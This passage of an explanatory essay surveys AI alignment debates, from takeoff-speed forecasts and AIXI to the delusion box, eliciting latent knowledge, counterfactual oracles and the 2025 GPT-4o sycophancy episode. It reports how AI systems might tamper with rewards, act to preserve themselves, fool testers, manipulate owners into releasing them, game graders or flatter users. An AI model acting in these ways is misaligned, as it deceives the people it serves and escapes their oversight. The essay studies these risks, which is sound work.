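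Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that such an AI is possible. He views the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a fairly uniform learning system. People have used essentially the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that there is a fairly simple learning method that researchers have not yet found, and that language models make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

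Byrnes thinks this explains why the arrival could be abrupt. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but it is unclear how far imitation can take them beyond what people know. A brain-like AI would learn from scratch. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to play as well as a good human takes a lot of work, but making it superhuman after that takes little more.

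| | Byrnes's estimate for brain-like AI |
|---|---|
| Research needed between the first impressive results and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |
| Hardware to train one at human level | About one gaming graphics chip |
| People or groups able to train one, once the method is known | Tens of thousands |

By comparison, Byrnes notes, the scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years of research for the same gain in ability. He expects developers to have barely finished testing the new AI when it becomes superintelligent, so it would probably have no customers before then. The world would have better chips and chatbots but would otherwise look much like ours.

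This brings back the brain-in-a-box scenario without assuming that AI has made no progress. Society may have years of experience with language models but none with the system that matters. Rules that track giant data centres would also miss a project that needs one graphics chip. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work on the safety of brain-like AI while such AI still looks unimportant, and they can start from the study of real brains.

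Byrnes answered the objection that somebody would already have found a much better method if one existed. He noted that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that the proof might still turn out to be elegant. AI helped to produce a proof in November 2026. The proof supports his point that valuable ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, but it counts against his expectation that language models would remain research aids comparable to a search engine. If AI can help find long-sought proofs, it may also help find the new method, perhaps sooner than people would alone.

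A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* raised a stronger objection: language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but getting from there to today's systems still took many years of research. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, which would make it useful earlier and its rise more gradual. Byrnes replies to arguments of this kind by asking what would hold the new AI back once it had begun to do impressive things, and he sees no good candidate. But his timetable depends on how well a half-finished version of the method would work, and the brain shows only that the method exists.

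Byrnes discussed his forecast again in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, after the interviewer was surprised by how capable and well behaved Anthropic's coding agent had become. Byrnes expects the danger to come from something other than language models, so their good behaviour does not count against his view.

### A steam wagon without brakes

Most people who expect gradual progress find it reassuring. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public arguments about AI risk, reconstructs their argument that a sudden takeover is unlikely because people will develop advanced AI step by step, learn more at each step, and be able to add safeguards as they go. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) count what they call the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument among the three most popular replies to warnings of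 extinction.

Steam power developed gradually, but earlier experience did not prepare anyone for one early mistake. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and other inventors improved on it for decades. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle but neglected to give it proper brakes, and by some accounts it ran into a wall. Pumps are stationary, so seventy years of work on them had not taught anyone how to stop a moving vehicle.

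Cugnot's successors could learn from his vehicle's crash into a wall, but the worry about AI is that developers might not survive an equivalent mistake. Suppose a company has a model that is almost powerful enough to be dangerous. Its staff learn to detect when the model is faking good behaviour, find out why, and correct it. Then they train a much stronger model with the same methods. The methods fail in a way that a few months of work could fix, but the new model is capable enough to pass the tests that caught the old one, so the staff see good results and release it. Competition makes this worse, since a company may skip even the repairs it knows how to make.

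Gradual progress lets developers learn from early failures, but it doesn't by itself make later generations of AI safer. Suppose each new generation has a 20% chance of defeating the existing safety methods, and that developers can survive and repair such failures in the first nine generations but not in the tenth. They will probably see one or two failures and fix them. The tenth generation still has a 20% chance of disaster, unless they learned something from the earlier repairs that applies to it.

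Smaller steps alone barely reduce the risk. If developers split a last step with a 20% chance of failure into two steps with a 10% chance each, the total risk is still 19%. Smaller steps help more when developers can learn between them. If a failure at the first step would be survivable and would teach developers enough to prevent one at the second, they face only the risk they have not yet learned about.

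The argument Yudkowsky and Soares make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) does not depend on an AI being built in a basement or arriving in an unchanged world. They start from the fact that developers grow an AI rather than design it, so nobody understands what most of its parameters do. Developers therefore cannot inspect the parameters to find out the AI's goals, or rely on good behaviour in training to reveal them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the first AI that could defeat humanity to a space probe, which has to work after launch because no one can go up to repair it.

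In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used the book's argument to stress-test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand the systems they approve. One check asks whether each simplification is true enough for the decision at hand. Yudkowsky and Soares simplify by describing a single launch, with mistakes survivable before it but not after. Garfinkel would expect danger to rise more gradually, with systems that can do serious but limited harm coming first. The models that broke into real organisations in 2026 were of this kind, and several developers and testers changed their procedures afterwards. Experience with weaker models cannot settle whether those lessons will hold for a model that can outwit the people testing it.

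Garfinkel said he would be surprised if safety techniques completely failed to carry over while capabilities were improving smoothly. He also expected developers to have AI tools to help them check new systems. Both points are reasonable, but the second adds a risk, because developers would need a way to know that those tools were trustworthy.

### The record up to late 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2.

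Steady improvement could produce this apparent leap in scores. If the difficulty of the projects follows a bell curve, with a few easy ones, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones, an agent that improves at a constant rate will pass few projects at first and many once it reaches the middle. On that assumption, the agents would have scored about 14% halfway through the 13 months, gaining 11 points in the first half and 27 in the second.

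The same results are also evidence about whether one project can get far ahead. According to Anthropic's figures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21%, half of Fable's score. If the bell curve is roughly right, that gap equals a little over four months of progress at the average rate. Four months could matter a great deal in a race, but it is much less than the lead the team in the basement would have over everyone else.

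Progress in automating AI research has also been quick and uneven. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In October the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. This is close to what Garfinkel described, where AI takes over the parts of a job at different times and research doesn't become automatic in any single year.

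Two statements from Google DeepMind about AI's effect on its progress seem contradictory but can both be true. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, the company reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, called AI's help in building new AI a major factor in its recent gains. If new advances are getting harder to find, progress would slow down without AI's help, and a large contribution from AI may be keeping it steady. The gains may also have been too recent to appear in the October figures.

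These results fit Hanson's side of the 2008 debate in several ways. Progress has come from large numbers of people and enormous spending, and competing companies have built on the same published methods. But Hanson had expected the great change to come from copying human brains into computers, and machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about generality, since one kind of model is good at many things, but it did not come from the small team with modest data and computing power that he had imagined.

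Neither side has yet seen the outcome of the feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady", and argues that governments should urgently prepare for that to change. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates how likely a self-sustaining acceleration is if computing power and human labour stay fixed. AI would have to take on more research tasks fast enough, and the computing power it needs for the tasks it already does would have to fall fast enough. Progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

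Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli finds that the first condition probably holds and that the second could go either way, with the acceleration occurring in 49% of the simulations. This is like knowing only that r is close to 1 in the invented example from the 2008 debate. The speed at which AI becomes more efficient accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other factor in the model, and Tadepalli asks for better data on it.

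The companies that train the leading models hold much of that data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that an acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories before their products had much effect on the economy. Outsiders would then have to rely on what the companies chose to publish about their own research.

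## Supposing unlimited computing power and perfect data, 2011 to 2022

Tadepalli's forecast depends on how much computing power AI researchers have. In the 2010s, several alignment researchers assumed unlimited computing power, and some also assumed perfect data. They never expected to have either, but wanted to know which problems would remain if they did.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, chose its research problems this way. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Soares wrote that researchers should look for problems they could not solve even if the task were much easier, for example if they had enormous computing power and a very simple goal. One of his main examples was the history of computer chess.

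### Perfect chess

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. He correctly concluded that somebody was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess position does not determine the next move.

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) supplied the idea Poe lacked. A program can list every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. The list is finite because a game is a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move (*Unbounded analysis*, an article on MIRI's method). The program then works backwards from the final positions, labelling each position it reaches. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position,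 and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. Once the program has labelled every position, it can play perfectly.

No real computer could finish this search. Shannon then described programs that look a limited number of moves ahead and score the positions they reach, for instance by counting pieces. Programmers needed another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But Poe could not even have started, because he did not know what a chess program would have to compute.

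The method relies on the fact that a program that solves a problem on an ordinary computer also solves it on one with unlimited computing power. Anyone who cannot say what program to run on the unlimited computer therefore cannot write the practical program either.

### An ideal agent in one line

AIXI, an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, does for rewards roughly what Shannon's search did for chess. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines its choice of action at step k as:

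aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

At each step the agent takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. Its life ends at step m. The rest of the formula is easiest to read from the right:

- q is a computer program that might be the agent's environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The sum over q includes only programs that would produce exactly the observations and rewards in question, given the agent's actions.
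- 2^−ℓ(q) is the weight of each program. Every extra bit halves it, so simple explanations count for more.
- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the end.
- Each Σ over o and r averages over what the agent might receive next, and each max assumes that it will then choose its best action. The two alternate because the agent sees the result of one action before it chooses another.
- arg max picks the action that leads to the highest average total.

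Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so the agent treats it as 80% likely. If the shorter program is right, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. If the longer one is right, the left button gives nothing and the right button gives 3. The expected reward is 0.8 for pressing left and 0.6 for pressing right, so the agent presses left. If it receives nothing, the shorter program no longer fits, and the agent presses right from then on.

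Hutter called AIXI a mathematical "solution" to the problem of AI, using quotation marks because nobody can run it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a longer introduction to the theory, calls this AIXI's major drawback. Researchers did build a rough approximation, which learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper limit on a formal measure of intelligence, although no computer can calculate that measure either.

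AIXI gave alignment researchers a precisely defined superintelligence, so they could say exactly what was wrong with it. AIXI pursues a reward that it receives from outside. MIRI asked instead how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Because the computer receives no diamond score, it would have to find diamond in its own model of the world by identifying carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. It would also have to keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. AIXI cannot do this because it compares only the outputs of the programs it considers and never examines their contents. In 2015 nobody knew how to write a diamond-maximising program for a computer of any size.

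People could reward the computer whenever it made diamonds, but it might find an easier way to get the reward. When Soares described problems that AIXI's approach could solve, he had to put the source of the score in an indestructible box. If the box could be broken, the best plan would very likely be to break it open and set the score to its maximum.

### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined this possibility in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They placed a device they called a delusion box between an ideal agent and its surroundings. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which at first changes nothing. At each step, the agent can both act on the world and reprogram the box. They then compared four agents that differ mainly in what they try to maximise.

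The first agent maximises reward, as AIXI does. It can program the box to report the highest reward at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Ignoring it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time:

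P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the agent cheats once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it cheats by the time it is 91% sure.

The second agent's designers defined its goal by what it observes, so it programs the box to show the goal achieved if that is quicker than achieving it. The third agent tries to predict its observations correctly, so it feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Both agents stop observing the world, whereas the reward-maximiser can fake its reward and still observe everything else.

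Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, has no lasting use for the box. It gains most from observations that rule out many possible environments, and it learns nothing about the world from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau suggested that such an agent might be the best basis for general AI. They meant that it would do what its design specified, but nothing in the design would stop it from learning about people by experimenting on them.

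Hutter guessed that AIXI would probably not tamper with its reward in this way, much as a sensible person avoids drugs, because an early death would reduce its long-term reward. But the second half of the 2011 paper let the environment alter or destroy the agent's code, and the reward-maximiser still used the box. In the case analysed, it behaved exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because only a change to its code could reduce its reward. The paper presents these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems, and some cover only special cases.

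The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed to define an agent's utility by its model of the world instead of by its observations. An agent that wanted diamonds would then gain nothing from a fake picture of diamonds, because its model would show no more diamonds than before. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but adds that an agent without one will have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. The proposal solves the delusion box problem if somebody can say where in the model the diamonds are, which MIRI could not do.

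### What behaviour reveals about values

An AI might avoid these difficulties by working out for itself what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's behaviour and infers the rewards that person is pursuing. In 2015, Paul Christiano asked how well this could work with perfect data. In his "easy goal inference problem", the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

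Nobody knew how to do even this. An AI with the table can imitate the person perfectly, but to do better than the person it must know which of their actions are mistakes. Simple assumptions about error are good enough for a narrow task such as driving, but probably not for designing a city. People's decisions there come from many interacting habits and biases, and no one has a principled account of what a perfect version of the person would do.

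Christiano based his assumptions on what he expected ordinary progress to supply. He expected AI companies to learn to predict human behaviour fairly well without help from alignment researchers, so he assumed perfect prediction and looked for what would still be missing.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that something must be. They described a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The AI knows the person's complete policy π, meaning what they do in every situation. It needs to find the right pair among all those for which:

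p(R) = π

Suppose somebody always chooses tea over coffee. At least three pairs fit.

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | What an AI should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Tea |
| Perfectly perverse tea hater | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward | Coffee |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Always picks tea | Either |

Watching a million more cups would not help, since all three explanations predict tea every time. Asking the person would not help either, because what people say is part of their behaviour, and a perfectly perverse tea hater would claim to love tea. Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that behaviour.

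Surprisingly, the theorem shows that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with such problems, does not rule out the perverse tea hater, even though it looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits can generate the policy if p is applied to R. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into an explanation of the person as a rational lover of everything they do, a perverse hater of it, or a creature of habit. These three odd explanations are therefore always about as short as the shortest one. Putting a minus sign in front of both p and R leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a person's real values from their exact opposite.

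They also conjectured that the true explanation is considerably longer than the odd ones, because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number sways people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odd explanations each take 1,000,100 bits and the true one takes 1,001,000. Weighting programs as AIXI does would make the true explanation 2⁹⁰⁰ times less likely than each odd one. Program length depends on the programming language, however. Somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but they would have to know that explanation first.

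People constantly infer what others want, and often reach the same conclusions. The theorem applies to them too, so they must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and which behaviour counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann called these normative assumptions, and thought an AI with a few of them might be able to infer the rest from data.

### Planning for the worst case

Christiano later worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on methods that would succeed however AI turned out. In *My research methodology*, he describes thinking of a way to train an AI, then trying to tell a plausible story in which the AI deceives people and resists correction. He rejects the method if he can tell even one such story, even if it is unlikely to come true. He gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which he could tell no such story.

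The best-known product of this approach, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), also involves a diamond, which an AI protects in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A trained predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan, people rate the forecasts, and the AI carries out a plan that they rate highly. But some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must account for this to forecast the picture correctly, but people see only a diamond in the forecast.

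To fix this, people could train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using simple cases where they are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The other works out what a person would believe after watching the video, so it answers wrongly whenever the tampering is too clever for people to notice. If the people who label the training cases make any mistakes, the second reporter scores better than the first because it reproduces those mistakes.

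Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game between a builder, who proposes training methods, and a breaker, who describes cases where those methods fail. The builder might have one person tamper with the vault in ways that would fool other people, then label the results truthfully. The breaker replies that the reporter could learn to imitate someone who knows every trick a human could devise, and so would still miss tricks beyond human ability. If the builder uses AI assistants to improve people's understanding, the breaker replies that the predictor may have learned things the assistants could not explain without far more computing power.

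Readers objected that real networks are much messier than the simple predictors in these games. Christiano and his colleagues agreed, but saw no reason to think this would make an honest reporter easier to train. They also wanted a method ready in advance, because one that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another.

MIRI's method assumes something helpful and asks what is still missing, while Christiano's assumes bad luck, so that a solution would not depend on the path to the technology. Yet this work has led researchers to consider the path again. According to a later account of ARC's research by one of its staff, most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from the finished code except what it does. If a network's workings could be hidden this well in its parameters, no tool for analysing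 finished networks would succeed in the worst case. ARC therefore hopes to watch a network during training and record each new structure as it forms.

### The wrong kind of machine

In the first comment on MIRI's essay, Jacob Cannell objected that the method came from an older kind of computer science, which looks for exact solutions. He argued that machine learning resembles computer graphics, where programmers combine approximations and keep whatever works. He also thought that unlimited computing power could make a problem look harder than it is. A computer the size of Jupiter would predict the far future in enormous detail, and its programmers would have to define diamonds, or human happiness, in terms of its vast model of the world. Children, by contrast, start with a small model of the world and extend their values as it grows.

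Soares replied that anyone with too much computing power can leave some of it unused. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, answered that the assumption could still direct people's attention to the wrong places. He argued that AIXI has enough computing power to replace its whole picture of the world with a description in terms of particles, while a real system has to keep several models and switch between them, so it would never have to rediscover diamonds in one final model. It would still need to link its models to one another, but Sotala expected ordinary AI researchers to solve that problem because no general AI could work without a solution.

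Soares's best historical argument was about the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned with large collections of improvised rules. Their builders could have said that the world was too messy for anything better. Then Pearl and others developed a proper theory of probabilistic reasoning, which made a class of those rules obsolete. Cannell replied that this theory had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing them nearly everywhere.

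Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how their AI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to be able to explain the algorithm, and contrasted this with the reply that it was "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". A developer today would have to say something close to that reply. Cannell and Sotala were right about how people would build powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Soares later came to feel that their past alignment research had failed.

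But the first premise of Soares's essay, that it is dangerous to build a powerful system without understanding why it works, does not depend on how people build the system. In his example, two researchers in 2002 used a search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned part of the circuit board into a radio that picked up a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless somebody had thought to simulate radio waves. A defender of MIRI can therefore argue that the method identified a gap in people's understanding and that developers went ahead without filling it.

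*Unbounded analysis* acknowledges a different weakness, which is that researchers can accidentally assume away the thing that puzzles them. For example, they might study how an AI could safely design its successor by supposing that it can simulate the successor exactly. The AI would then have to be bigger than its successor, and the difficult question of how to trust a more capable system would disappear. The article says that a paper being too easy to write is a warning sign of this mistake.

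### When an even-if argument holds

An even-if argument holds in practice if nothing on the path to the assumed technology can remove the problem that is supposed to remain. The tea argument meets this condition as far as knowledge of behaviour goes, because it already assumes complete data on behaviour, which no future camera or survey can add to.

On the way, real developers obtained a huge amount of text in which people explain their choices, regret some of them and comment on other people's. A language model trained on this text will generate the answer that the tea drinker probably likes tea. This does not contradict the theorem, because perverse tea haters could have written the same text. Developers get a sensible answer because they assume that what people write about their wants is roughly true, which is a normative assumption. The theorem rules out learning values from behaviour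 alone, but it does not show that the missing assumptions are hard to supply. It also does not settle whether an AI that has learned what people want will act on it, which Barnett and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

The diamond argument held up less well, because the way AI was developed solved part of the problem. Training produced systems that can discuss how diamonds, carbon atoms and electrons relate, although nobody wrote an algorithm for building a model of those relations. Developers still cannot reliably find the concept of a diamond inside a system and make the system pursue real diamonds instead of convincing pictures. This is why the vault in the 2021 paper is so similar to the 2015 puzzle.

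An even-if argument can also fail because its ideal agent differs from real systems in a way that matters to the argument. AIXI maximises reward by definition, so it would use the delusion box to fake rewards. A trained network may have learned some other aim, as the CoinRun agent did, and an agent that aims only to run to the right has no reason to use the box. OpenAI's o3 came closer to the ideal agent during training, when it increasingly did what it predicted the grader would reward. Developers have to measure how far the 2011 result applies to a particular model.

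## Supposing a perfect oracle, 2012 to 2026

Some researchers hoped to avoid the dangers of a reward-maximising agent by building an oracle, an AI that could only answer questions. Giving a superintelligence safe goals had proved harder than expected, so limiting what it could do seemed worth trying. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed this proposal in *Thinking inside the box* and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. It would still influence the world through its answers, and a clever enough oracle might trick, bribe or blackmail its owners into giving it more power.

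### Google Maps as a model

That year Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that this oracle was still an agent, just one confined to a box. His essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation later renamed MIRI, proposed what he called tool AI. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out, whereas a tool does the same calculation but shows the user the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives.

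Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Nothing in this process would lead it to mislead the driver, who can ignore the advice or ask for another route. Karnofsky thought nearly all software could work this way, and that general AI would too by default. When software calculates the best action in a separate step, programmers can leave out the instruction to carry it out.

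Karnofsky also thought a tool would be safer than an agent with carefully designed goals. Even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked a proof that a superintelligence's goals were good for humanity, he put the chance of disaster from switching it on above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. With a tool, people could test a proposed goal before any machine acted on it.

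Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the proposal left four parts unexplained. The tool has to understand what the user wants, predict what each plan would do, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain that plan. He expected that designing these parts safely would take much the same research as designing a safe agent.

Even explaining a recommendation is difficult. A chess computer can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for it is a tree of billions of positions. Designers might therefore reward the tool for plans that people understand and accept, but then its words would be selected for their effect on people. In an example Yudkowsky took from one of his readers, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will soon die whatever happens. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which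 eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

An argument that begins with a perfect oracle assumes away this kind of trouble. In such an argument, the oracle tells the truth and is calibrated, meaning events it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. The oracle also has no interest in the effects of its answers, and its owners want only answers from it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

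Google Maps affects the traffic it predicts. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen points out that many drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic and can make it worse. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues worked out how an AI rewarded for accurate forecasts is affected when its forecasts influence the outcome.

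People usually reward forecasters with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what they believe. Squared error is one such rule. If the oracle announces a probability p, its squared error is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. Such a rule is guaranteed to reward honesty only if the announcement cannot affect the event.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an oracle announces the probability p of a run on a bank. Depositors hear the forecast and react, so the true probability becomes:

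q = 0.1 + 0.8p

The oracle is accurate only if it announces 50%, because any other announcement leads to a true probability different from the one announced. If it announces p and the true probability is then q, its expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

| Announced probability of a run | True probability after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
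| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The accurate forecast gets the worst score of all. The expected error equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where the first term measures how unpredictable the event is and the second measures how wrong the forecast is. An announcement of 50% is exactly right, but the event is then as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the expected error is 0.25. An announcement of 100% makes a run 90% likely. The forecast is wrong by ten percentage points, which adds only 0.01 to the 0.09 from the remaining uncertainty, for a total of 0.10.

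Forecasts of 0% and 100% score equally well here, although the first calms depositors and the second makes a run very likely. If the true probability of a run were instead 0.11 + 0.8p, where p is the forecast, a forecast of 100% would score best, with an error of 0.09 compared with 0.11 for a forecast of 0%. An oracle that chose forecasts to maximize its score would then make a run very likely, even if it had no goal involving banks.

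Oesterheld and colleagues proved that changing the scoring rule only partly solves this problem. For questions with two possible outcomes, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to the accurate one. But those rules penalize errors enormously more at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained on them might learn to forecast badly where the penalties were small. For three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts.

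Whether an oracle would exploit its influence also depends on how developers train it. Reinforcement learning that tried many announcements and kept whichever scored best would tend to find extreme forecasts. But Oesterheld and colleagues describe methods that adjust each forecast to the results of the previous one and ignore how the adjustment itself affects the outcome. In the bank example, an oracle that first announced a 90% chance of a run would see runs 82% of the time and announce 82% next. Its later forecasts would be 76% and 70%, and it would eventually settle at 50%. Pretraining is safer still in this respect, since a model's prediction cannot change a text that somebody has already written.

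More than one forecast can be accurate once announced, so accuracy alone does not always determine what the oracle should say. In the bank example that Oesterheld and colleagues use, depositors react in a more complicated way, and forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of failure would all be accurate. If training sets each forecast to the chance of failure that the last one produced, an oracle that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%. Both final forecasts are accurate, but the bank will probably fail in the second case because training started from a higher number.

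### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to remove the incentive. As a worst case, they assumed a superintelligent oracle that maximises reward and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it. In their design, a random process hides a small share of the answers from everyone. An automatic system later compares each hidden answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. For all other questions, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down before people read its answer.

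The oracle can earn reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen in that case. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design a counterfactual oracle. If the chance of a bank run is 10% when there is no forecast, the oracle announces 10%. Once depositors read this, the true chance rises to 18%. The forecast is now too low, but the oracle no longer has any reason to cause a panic.

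A small neural network made the same error in an experiment where it predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if investors saw a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were hidden from investors, but its error never went away when investors saw them.

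This safety limits both the oracle's training and the questions people can ask. If developers hide 1% of the answers, the oracle learns nothing from the other 99%. Every question also needs a result that a machine can check. To ask whether a medical treatment works, doctors would have to be ready to test it even when the oracle's answer stayed hidden. They could not ask a second oracle instead of running the test, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second's answer.

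Armstrong and O'Rourke also described a low-bandwidth oracle, which has to choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade people to release it, but an answer as short as "yes" could still start a bank run. Splitting a long answer among several such oracles can bring the danger back, since fragments that are harmless separately may combine into a harmful message.

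Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers limits what it can say, whatever its aims are. The counterfactual design controls which answers earn reward, so it protects people only from an AI that pursues that reward. A trained network may have learned a different aim, as the agent that ran past its coin did. The counterfactual design also needs a checking system that the oracle cannot tamper with, because a superintelligence that could reach that system would have a strong reason to manipulate it.

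### Answers that please

To make a model truthful, somebody has to judge its answers, and people often like answers that agree with them. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of the 27th and began restoring the previous version the next day.

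OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer, but user ratings can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much weight on short-term feedback.

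The tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and trusted the users' verdict. It later called this the wrong decision. User approval was a poor way to detect flattery, because flattery makes people like a model more.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI had already written the right goal into its published guidelines, which had a section against flattery, but its rewards had trained the model to flatter users. OpenAI found the problem within days because the flattery was obvious. A model that agreed with its users slightly too often might have stayed in use for much longer.

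### Answers that guess

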